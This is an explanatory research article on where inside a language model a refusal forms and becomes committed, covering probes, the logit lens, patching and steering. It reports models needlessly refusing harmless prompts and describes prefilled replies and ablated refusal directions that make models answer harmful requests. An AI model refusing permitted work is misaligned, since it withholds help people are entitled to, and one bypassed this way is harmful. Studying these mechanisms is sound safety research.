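# When a language model commits to refusing or complying

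## What happens inside a model between a request and a refusal

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations, and part of that training teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. The model generates a refusal one piece at a time, as it does any other text. Something in the network must make the refusal more likely than an answer, and researchers can record and alter the internal states of many models to try to find out where and when that happens.

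Models respond differently to the borderline but harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?", which a programmer might ask when a program written in the Python language has frozen. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts for catching needless refusals, treats "kill" as a homonym with a violent sense and an ordinary technical one. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a conventionally fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 answered the question with an apology and a line about "illegal or harmful activities". In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) asked the same question of Olmo-3-7B, a base model (one that has not yet gone through chat training), and it gave no refusals in eight attempts.

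### From the request to the first word

Before the question reaches the network, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. The last marker opens the assistant's turn. A tokenizer then cuts the whole string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives typical sizes. The smaller model has 24 layers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and it keeps a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token in the text.

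That vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a plain running sum. For the token at position t, after layer l,

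$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h_t^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer writes something that cancels it. A signal that marks a request as suspicious can therefore sit in the stream for many layers before anything uses it.

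In a chat model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the example, "kill" comes before "Python process", so the vector at "kill" never receives the information that the target is a computer program, however many layers it passes through. The model can combine "kill" with its object only at later positions, at "process" or at the template markers after the question mark. The final positions of the prompt are therefore a natural place to look for a tendency to refuse.

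After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities, which the software uses to draw one token at random. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. The randomness matters for borderline requests, and it can also affect replies to plainly harmful ones. When Wang and colleagues fixed the first word of Olmo's reply to a plainly harmful prompt as "Okay" and sampled the rest eight times, five replies were refusals and three were not.

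### Depth and token position

Each step of a language model's computation has a depth and a token position. Depth is how far the step is through the layers of one forward pass, which is a single run of the network from embeddings to logits. Token position is the step's place in the sequence of prompt and generated text. Researchers can look for the layer or the token position at which a model settled on refusing, but finding one doesn't give them the other.

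What attention can read from earlier positions depends on its layer. Attention at layer 21 can read what layers 1 to 20 wrote there, but attention at layer 5 can read only what the first four layers wrote. If layer 20 produces a strong push towards refusal at one position, that push can reach the lower layers at later positions only through the tokens the model generates, which re-enter at the bottom and pass through every layer.

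A chat model without a chain of thought (written reasoning that precedes the answer) begins its answer with the first token it generates, be it "Sorry" or "Sure", as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. Any lean toward refusing or complying that shows in that token must therefore come from the computation over the prompt. The first few tokens also strongly affect the rest of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changed a model's probabilities over the first tokens of its output, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way. Wang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B normally refused 5.5% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, but refused 89.1% when they fixed the opening of its reply as "I'm sorry".

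This suggests only that the model has largely leaned one way by then. The prompt fixes the probabilities for the first token, but the token drawn can still go against that lean. The model also keeps processing the request after it begins to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that open an assistant's turn and inserted them partway through a reply. The internal states at those markers separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than the states at the last word of the reply, and the separation grew as the reply went on.

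Reasoning models can commit to refusing or complying at many more points because they write a chain of thought before answering. In gpt-oss, this reasoning goes in a separate channel from the final answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. With 24 layers per token, that makes about 480,000 combinations of layer and position. A question about a frozen program would need far fewer tokens, but even a paragraph of reasoning gives thousands of combinations. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the model could commit at the transition from prompt to reasoning, at any point during the reasoning, or at the transition from reasoning to answer. Their experiments show that the reasoning affects the outcome.

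### The refusal margin

To say how strongly a model leans, one needs a number. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, use a refusal margin G, which compares two fixed lists of opening tokens. Their refusal list R includes "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and their compliance list C includes "Sure", "Here", "To" and "Okay". With $z_t$ for the logit of token t at the first position of the reply,

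$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t}$$

Each term is a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentiated logits. Converting logits to probabilities divides every exponential by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. G is therefore the log-probability of starting with a refusal opener minus the log-probability of starting with a compliance opener. When G is positive, the model leans towards refusing.

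Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lists hold two tokens each and that the question about the Python process gives these logits:

| Opening token | List | Logit | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | refusal | 2.0 | 7.39 |
| Sorry | refusal | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| To | compliance | 3.0 | 20.09 |
| Sure | compliance | 1.0 | 2.72 |

The refusal exponentials add up to 9.04 and the compliance ones to 22.80, so G = 2.20 − 3.13 = −0.93. The model is therefore about two and a half times as likely to open with compliance as with refusal. If it could choose only among these tokens, it would still begin a refusal in about 28 of 100 draws. Many experimenters sample at a "temperature" of 0.6, which means dividing the logits by 0.6 first, and that would cut the refusals to about 16 in 100. Raising the logit of "I" from 2 to 4 would bring G to +0.90 and make refusal more likely than compliance.

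Computing the margin takes one forward pass and no generated text, but it measures only the first token of a reply. *Think Before Refusal* shows one way this can fail. A version of Llama 2 with some training in reflecting on safety began its reply to the Python question by saying that killing a process is "generally not recommended", then suggested a restart. That is a polite refusal, or close to one, but its first word, "It", is on neither of Foo and Lee's lists. "Okay" is on their compliance list, yet Wang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B refused 81.9% of unsafe prompts when its reply opened with a paragraph break and then "Okay", and 38.2% when a plain space came before the word. Replies can also change course after they begin, as when Olmo repeated a harmful question, as if about to answer it, and then declined.

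Foo and Lee checked how often the sign of G matched a judgement of the full reply in one model, Qwen2.5-Omni. The two matched for 81% of 180 replies, and for 97% of those where G was above 3 or below −3. Agreement dropped to 70% where they had altered the model's internal states and the margins were near zero. So the measure is least reliable on borderline requests, where the timing of a decision is most interesting. Part of the problem may be that the models themselves are inconsistent. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) always took the most likely token instead of sampling, yet 18 of 256 harmless prompts flipped from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same model.

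One remedy is to define the margin over whole answers. An experimenter samples many replies, has a judge label each one, and subtracts the logarithm of the share that comply from the logarithm of the share that refuse. This takes far more computation, but it also works for reasoning models, whose first token after the prompt begins a chain of thought and gives little information about the answer.

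### Reading and changing internal states

Two of the standard tools observe a model's internal states without changing them. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on recorded internal states, for example to predict from the residual stream at layer 12 whether the model will refuse. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and compares it with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it there. Foo and Lee found an early layer where a harmful-versus-harmless contrast was almost perfectly readable, yet removing it barely changed G.

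The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to a residual-stream vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which tokens that vector already makes likely. Computing G this way at every layer shows how it develops. The lens can miss information encoded in a form that the output matrix can't decode, which often happens in early layers.

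Patching tests causes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs: one on a first prompt, to store its internal states; one on a second prompt; and a repeat of the second in which a stored state replaces the corresponding one. For refusal, the pair could be the Python question and the same sentence with a person in place of the process. If the donor is the run that supplies the state and the recipient the run that receives it, the normalised patching effect is

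$$E = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{recipient}}}{G_{\text{donor}} - G_{\text{recipient}}}$$

E is 0 if the replacement left the recipient's margin unchanged and 1 if it fully reproduced the donor's margin. If the donor has G = 6, the recipient −1 and the patched run 2.5, then E = 3.5/7 = 0.5. Zhang and Nanda advise making the second prompt by swapping words, because the common alternative, adding random noise to the embeddings, can push the network into states it never normally enters. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did.

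*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting a state from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. It also recommends measures on a logarithmic scale, such as G, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. Patching the last layer's vector at the final position always gives E = 1, regardless of where the model computed the decision, because the logits depend only on that vector.

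Steering and ablation change a state along a chosen direction, a vector r of length 1. For refusal, experimenters usually take the average state over harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones and scale the result to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it, and ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along it:

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r$$

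If h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering tests whether adding more of the direction produces more refusals, and ablation tests whether the model's refusals depend on it. If either one changes how often a model refuses, r is a refusal direction.

These tools do not all identify the same layers. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. The difference between its internal states when it refused and when it complied grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Some of that growth occurs because these vectors generally lengthen with depth, but a separate calculation of which layers raised the refusal token's logit also singled out layer 18. They then took harmful prompts the model had been answering and steered it along a harmful-versus-harmless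 direction at every step of generation. This restored a refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller mismatch in a version of Gemma-2-9B. Steering reduced successful attacks by 8 percentage points at layers 27–31 and by 4.6 at layers 37–41, although patching had its largest effects at the later layers. It is unclear whether Sarvam-30B decided at the earlier layers, where steering was more effective, at layer 18, where the signs of refusal were strongest, or at neither.

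## Four meanings of "where the decision is made"

The results from Sarvam-30B are puzzling only if "decided" has a single meaning. Call the refusal or the compliant answer the outcome. Call a place in the computation a site, for example the states leaving one layer, or the text up to one token position. Someone who says that a model decides at a certain site may mean any of four things:

- The outcome is legible there. A stated reader, such as a linear probe, can predict it from the internal state at that site.
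- An intervention there changes it. A stated edit, such as patching or steering, turns refusals into compliance or the reverse. The sites where an edit works make up its causal window.
- The outcome is committed there. From that site onwards, no edit in a stated set will change it.
- The outcome is expressed there. It shows in the output itself, either in the final logits or at the first token where a reader of the text can tell what the answer is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, find that token with a parser, a program that looks for a recognisable answer.

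Kompella and Mahajan's steering experiments on Sarvam-30B measure a causal window, while the growing difference between the model's internal states is evidence about legibility. Neither was a test of commitment, but steering restored some refusals even at layer 14, so in at least those cases the model had not yet committed by that layer.

Researchers use the word "commitment" for several of these properties. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four chat models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank the answer letters at every layer. They say a model commits at the layer where the average rank of its eventual answer improves most. This was layer 25 in Qwen3-4B, and layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B on three of the four question sets. Before that layer, the letter the lens ranked highest was correct about as often as a guess. Their criterion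 measures only how legible the answer is through the logit lens.

Other definitions track a preference through the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines commitment as the earliest tested point in an agent's reasoning after which its preferred action never changes. Zhang and colleagues also require the log-odds of the eventual answer to reach 2, a probability of about 88%. Both definitions describe a preference that remains stable when nobody intervenes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "commitment-to-respond state" for the internal state at a single prompt position, to distinguish it from earlier states that mostly reflect the input.

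### Legibility without control, and the reverse

Other experiments have found the same gap as Foo and Lee between what a state contains and what the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers trained on nested brackets. Probes recovered the depth of nesting, a distance between brackets and the identity of the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but performance collapsed when attention to the most recent open bracket was blocked.

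Sometimes a probe succeeds at every layer, so it can't single one out. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two kinds of task with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, but the causal effect centred on layer 5. The two tasks used different words, and that difference alone was enough for the probe to distinguish them.

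Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, steered models along the direction a probe had learned. The experiment covered six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, each at eight stages of training. The probes were nearly perfect at every size and stage, but in 43 of the 48 combinations, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering equally far in a random direction.

The mismatch can also run the other way. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count objects. It has one vector for each patch of the image and a separate summary vector that it uses to produce the count. In the middle layers, copying an object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a probe could recover little about the count from such vectors. In the final layers, the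 probe was more than 90% accurate on them, but copying them didn't change the answer. A probe could already read the count from the summary vector with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but replacing that vector changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to the summary vector in the middle layers, so later writes outweigh a change made there.

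### Why "already determined" is true from the start

A forward pass contains no random step, so its outcome is always determined before the first layer. Asking at which layer the outcome becomes determined therefore can't locate the decision within the model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) accordingly treats the pass as a deterministic causal model in which the prompt is the only outside input. The random draw of a token comes after the pass. Rounding can differ slightly between runs on real hardware, which may be why Nguyen and colleagues saw some borderline prompts flip, but these differences don't show that the decision happens at any particular layer.

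Write $H^{(l)}$ for the states at all token positions after layer l. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before, so for every l

$$H^{(l+1)} = F_{l+1}\left(H^{(l)}\right), \qquad p = g_l\left(H^{(l)}\right)$$

where p is the list of output probabilities and $g_l$ stands for all the layers still to come. The states at any depth therefore fix p completely. It matters that H covers every position, because attention can bring a single position's vector information that it lacked before.

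Later layers can't add anything either. If Y is any property of the prompt or of the model's answer probabilities, then

$$I\left(H^{(l+1)};Y\right) \le I\left(H^{(l)};Y\right)$$

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses it to prove that a reader who sees several layers at once learns no more than one who sees only the earliest of them.

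In principle, every layer preserves all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost every setting of a model's weights, two different prompts never produce exactly the same state at the last token. The result extends to the full set of states at any layer. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, with no collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the output probabilities. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and coarse rounding can break it. Where it holds, a powerful enough reader could recover the prompt from any layer, run the model on it and predict the output perfectly.

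How easy the outcome is to read does change with depth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) compares a printout of a file's raw bytes with an image. The printout contains more information, but a person gets more from the image. In the paper's experiments, linear classifiers did better on deeper layers, even though those layers held no new information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a measure that counts only the information a reader with limited computing power can use. Computation can create this usable information, so a claim about legibility has to specify the reader.

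The prompt therefore determines the output probabilities before any layer runs, so we can't tell sites apart by whether the output is already determined there. We have to ask what would have happened if something had interfered with the computation.

Embryologists ask the same question about cells. *Building Principles for Constructing a Mammalian Blastocyst Embryo* defines a cell as committed if it keeps its fate after being moved to a different environment. Tracking undisturbed mouse embryos shows a bias in the fate of cells at the 16-cell stage. But when experimenters combined outer cells from that stage with other cells, they found that the outer cells were not yet committed. Outer cells committed only after the 32-cell stage.

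Whether tissue counts as committed also depends on the test. According to *Tissue interactions in the developing chick diencephalon*, tissue is "specified" if it keeps its fate in a neutral culture and "determined" if it keeps that fate even after being grafted to another part of the embryo. *Embryonic and extraembryonic tissues during mammalian development* calls determination irreversible only in normal development and without disease.

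### Commitment relative to a perturbation class

The equivalent for a neural network is a perturbation class, Π: a stated set of edits with a maximum size. Each edit π acts at some site k(π). Let Y be the outcome of the undisturbed run and $Y_\pi$ the outcome with the edit. The outcome is committed at site k, relative to Π and a tolerance ε, if

$$M(k) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; k(\pi)\ge k} \Pr\left(Y_\pi \ne Y\right) \le \varepsilon$$

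The commitment point is the smallest k for which M(k) ≤ ε, meaning that no permitted edit at k or later changes the outcome with probability above ε. The probability is taken over a stated set of prompts and any random sampling. If the software samples tokens, the runs with and without the edit should use the same random draws, so that chance alone doesn't count as a change. For a single prompt, with the outcome defined as the sign of the refusal margin, the probability is 0 or 1. Estimating the commitment point from a limited number of runs is a separate problem.

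Once an outcome is committed, it stays committed. Every edit available at k + 1 or later is also available at k or later, and the maximum over a smaller set can't be larger. So M(k + 1) ≤ M(k), and if M(k) is within the tolerance, M(k + 1) is too. This proof depends on including later edits in M(k). Patching Huang and Chang's summary vector had no effect in the middle layers but changed the answer in the final ones, so testing one layer at a time would have classified the count as committed and then uncommitted.

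Enlarging the class of allowed edits can move the commitment point later but never earlier. If the class is empty, every outcome is committed from the start, which is the determinism argument. If the class includes edits that overwrite the final logits, nothing is committed until the output. The commitment point is informative only for classes between these extremes.

How much an edit affects the answer depends heavily on its size and kind. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) calls a model's early commitments irrevocable, meaning that no later layer reverses the answer in an ordinary run. In the small models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, most of an edit to a recalled fact disappeared within one or two layers if the edit was smaller than about 1.2 times the distance between the states for two competing facts. Larger edits could still redirect the answer.

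For rhymes, the kind of edit mattered more. Six standard methods of changing the residual stream failed to redirect a rhyme in Gemma. Jacopin then edited sparse features, which are components of the internal state that a separately trained network picks out. At the last token of the prompt, this raised the probability of the word "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457. The results from the six standard methods would suggest that the model was committed to the rhyme throughout, but the feature edits show that the rhyme could still be changed.

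Even "delete this component" doesn't specify a size. Ahmad and colleagues took pairs of statements, one true and one false, and put every edit to a component on a single scale:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

Here m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on the current one. At λ = 1 the component keeps its original value, at 0 it is at the midpoint, and at −1 it takes its value from the other prompt. Setting the component to zero, or to its average over a dataset, gives a different λ for each prompt. A perturbation class could reasonably require λ to stay between −1 and 1, which keeps the component between two values it takes naturally.

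### A six-layer example

A toy network illustrates the differences. Its embedding contains two features, a and b, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Layer 2 writes s = a × b in a hidden direction that the output matrix ignores. Layer 5 reads the sign of s and adds +10 or −10 to the refusal margin, which starts at 0. Layer 6 subtracts 12 from the margin if a veto feature is present, which it never is in ordinary prompts. The other layers do nothing. The network refuses if the final margin is positive.

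An experimenter can flip the sign of s or add the veto to the state leaving any layer. For a prompt with s = +1, which the network normally refuses, the results are:

| State after layer | Margin seen by logit lens | Accuracy of best linear probe | Flipping s | Adding the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | no effect (s is still 0) | reverses the refusal |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | reverses the refusal | reverses the refusal |
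| 3 | 0 | 100% | reverses the refusal | reverses the refusal |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | reverses the refusal | reverses the refusal |
| 5 | +10 | 100% | no effect | reverses the refusal |
| 6 | +10 | 100% | no effect | no effect |

Before layer 2, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations of a and b correctly. A probe that could multiply a and b would classify all four correctly from the embedding onwards. The logit lens shows nothing until layer 5, so Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's criterion would place the decision there, three layers after s appears.

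Flipping s works after layers 2, 3 and 4, but not after layer 5, because no later layer uses s. A veto added after layer 5 still reaches layer 6 and brings the margin to 10 − 12 = −2. If the class contains only flips of s, the commitment point is layer 5, but if it also contains the veto, a refusal isn't committed until after layer 6. Compliance is committed one layer earlier than refusal, because the veto only pushes its margin from −10 to −22.

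The outcome appears only in the logits after layer 6. If a prompt contained both s = +1 and the veto from the start, the lens would show a margin of +10 after layer 5, indicating a strong refusal, but the network would then comply.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports a causal window closing in a real two-layer network that processes a rationale and then produces a claim. The experiment swapped the words of the rationale, then restored the rationale's original internal states at one layer. Restoring them after the first layer made 73–89% of claims follow the original rationale in the versions trained to keep rationale and claim consistent, and 31% in a version without that training. Restoring them after the second layer gave 0% in every version, because no layer remained to carry information from the rationale to the claim. This result shows only that edits at the rationale came too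 late, since an edit at the position of the claim could still have changed the output.

### Redundancy

Now suppose that layer 2 writes s into two channels and that layer 5 reads the sign of their sum. For a refusal the sum is 2. Setting one channel to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so layer 5 still writes +10. Setting both to 0 leaves the margin at 0, and flipping the sign of both turns the refusal into compliance. An experimenter who zeroed one channel at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

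Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the simplest counterfactual account, due to David Lewis, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the standard counterexample, in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither counts as a cause under this account. In the related case of preemption, a backup acts only if the main cause fails. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a backup neuron that would have fired if the main one had not.

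In 2024 Mueller noted that researchers had found preemption in language models but not yet clear overdetermination, since components with similar effects usually each add something measurable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, then reported that some connections in the early language model GPT-2 small behave like an OR gate: any one of them is enough, so removing one had little effect. They show that researchers can find the whole gate by restoring healthy connections in a corrupted run, but not by corrupting connections in a healthy run. The same holds in the toy network, where restoring either channel brings back the refusal if both start empty.

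Refusal also shows evidence of redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to select the 1% of neurons most important for refusing. The two selections shared only 3–6% of their combined neurons in each of four models, yet editing either selection was enough to make a model refuse.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another increases its effect and partly makes up for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this apparent redundancy usually comes from weaker opposition to the main signal rather than from a backup switching on. On their true-or-false task, they found components that push against the signal in every ordinary run, in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. Of 81 components downstream of the signal, 68 responded in proportion to it, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing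 it. Under either explanation, disabling a component changes what the rest of the network does, so the effect of a removal can understate the component's ordinary role.

A class that contains only single removals is therefore too weak. No single removal changes the two-channel network's outcome, so the network would count as committed from the embedding. Adding joint edits to both channels moves the commitment point to layer 5. Testing every combination of components in a real model is impossible, so researchers who claim commitment have to state which combinations they tried.

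### Objections to the definition

Some people prefer to use "decision" for the earliest sufficient cause of the outcome. In the toy network, a and b are already sufficient, and so is the prompt, which leads back to the trivial answer. Counting only single components avoids this and seems to select layer 2, where s first appears, but it makes sufficiency depend on the rest of the network, since s = +1 produces a refusal only if the veto is absent. If the network wrote one copy of s at layer 2 and another at layer 3, this criterion would still select layer 2, although deleting that copy would change nothing.

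Tracing an outcome back step by step also doesn't always lead to its earliest cause. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have survived anyway. Mueller expects chains like this, where the outcome doesn't depend on the first step, to be common among neurons and attention heads. They need not arise if each step is the whole residual stream, but then every step is sufficient for the outcome, all the way back to the embedding. The earliest sufficient component can still help explain what produced a refusal, but it doesn't show when the refusal could no longer be reversed.

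Defining the decision as the last reversible point comes much closer to commitment. For a given perturbation class, this point is the site before the commitment point. Without a class, it is trivially the final logits, because overwriting them can always reverse the outcome. Even with a class, no choice has to happen at that point. In the toy network, a veto could still reverse an ordinary refusal until layer 6. But layer 6 does nothing in such a refusal, so it would be misleading to say that the network decides to refuse there.

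All four properties can be measured in a deterministic system, even if one accepts the more sweeping objection that such a system decides nothing. That objection is partly a dispute about a word. Anyone who reserves "decision" for choices that could have gone differently in exactly the same circumstances can drop the word without affecting the measurements. Commitment concerns what happens in altered circumstances, which is well defined for a deterministic network. For example, flipping s after layer 3 makes the toy network comply every time. The bound in drift-diffusion models of human choice, a threshold at which deliberation ends, would also work if the noise in the evidence came from a deterministic source.

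The objection does rule out some ways of speaking. With a fixed prompt and no intervention, the output probabilities are determined at every layer. Saying that a model "had not yet decided" at layer 10 can therefore only mean that some specified edit, at layer 10 or later, would have changed the outcome.

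## Where a refusal can be read in the network

Probes and the logit lens read a model's activations without changing them, so they can show where a refusal can be read but not where the model is committed to it. Published results also cover three different things: whether the request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, and which words the model is about to write. On most test prompts these are correlated. Harmful requests get a reply that begins "I'm sorry", and harmless ones get an answer, so a probe trained on such prompts could be detecting any of the three. They differ when a model makes a mistake. For example, if a chat model refuses the question about killing a Python process, a probe for harm and a probe for refusal should give opposite results.

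### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to separate harm from refusal in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The mistakes were harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They computed the centre of the model's internal states for harmful requests that it refused, and another for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which centre the internal states for the mistakes were closer to.

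Activations for the requests that the model handled wrongly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and by the model's behaviour at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. A harmful request that the model answered was therefore closer to the refused harmful requests at the first position and to the answered harmless requests at the second.

Only template markers separate these two positions, and the model can attend to the whole request from both. In their online summary of the paper, Zhao and colleagues say they chose these positions because models refused harmful requests much less often when the closing markers were missing, which suggests that some refusals form at those markers. When they tested neighbouring positions, they found that prompts clustered by harmfulness only at the last token of the request. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025),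 in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, also argue that chat models rely heavily on the template tokens for safety decisions.

Subtracting one centre from the other gives a direction at each position. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But adding either direction to the states for harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions do different things.

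Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a test in which refusing a request and judging it harmful lead to opposite answers. After a request, such as one about making a cake, they asked whether it could cause harm, and the model was supposed to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". They found that adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, they report that either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

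This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies a request. It is less clear what the refusal direction represents, because answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. When a reader of the online summary raised this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly making the words that models use to refuse more likely.

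### Harm at layer 7, refusal at layer 20

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) compares the layers at which harmfulness and refusal can be read in gpt-oss-20b. By layer 7 of 24, probes could tell harmful content from benign content with 91% accuracy, but the refusal did not "consolidate" until around layer 20. COAI Research calls these 13 layers the "knowing-acting gap". The 91% figure doesn't measure how well a refusal could be predicted at layer 7. The study's announcement doesn't define "consolidate", so the size of the gap could depend on how consolidation is measured.

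The study also intervened on the model's internal states. Steering had the strongest effect in both directions at about layers 12 to 17, after harm had become readable but before the refusal consolidated. The late layers were harder to steer, and steering the last layer had no effect. Some features were active only on harmful prompts, and these were necessary for a refusal in this model but not sufficient. Removing them eliminated refusals, but adding them to benign prompts had no effect, even at high strength.

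Layer 20 may not determine whether gpt-oss-20b refuses, since the model writes a chain of thought before it answers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), starting the model's reasoning with an incriminating analysis made it refuse seven out of seven benign requests.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar separation across 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each pair a base model and its chat-trained version. They measured harm with linear probes on the vectors that each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the residual stream. For refusal, they used the logit lens to compute the refusal margin before and after each addition. For the feed-forward part of layer l, the change is

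$$w^{(l)} = G\left(h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right) - G\left(h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)}\right)$$

where G(h) is the margin that the lens gives for the state h. They averaged this over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so that a layer that pushed every prompt towards refusal would score zero.

Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and chat training did not consistently make it easier to detect. But in all 18 pairs, the feed-forward blocks raised the refusal margin on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, by a larger total in the chat model than in the base model. More of that total also came from late layers. The last quarter of the layers contributed 23% of it in the median base model, about what an even spread would give, and 64% in the median chat model.

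To check that chat training hadn't made these layers write more strongly in general, Weng and colleagues compared the refusal words with 16 matched lists of other words. Feed-forward writing towards refusal rose from 1.1 times the typical control list to 4.2 times after chat training. The exact depth is less certain, partly because the main comparison used a chat template only for the chat models. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in six pairs the same input, the increase remained, but its distribution over layers varied. The logit lens also tends to miss information in early layers, which could make refusal appear later than it does.

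### The refusal and its wording

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured all three kinds of legibility in Qwen2.5-7B, whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27. It reports the probe results as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What they read | Token position | Reader | Result |
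|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten kinds of harm the request involves | last token of the prompt | linear probe | AUROC 0.903 at layer 0 and 0.937 at layer 22 |
| Whether the model will refuse | last token of the prompt | linear probe at one chosen layer | AUROC at least 0.992 |
| The word "sorry" | third token of the reply | logit lens | first ranks top at layer 22 or 23 |

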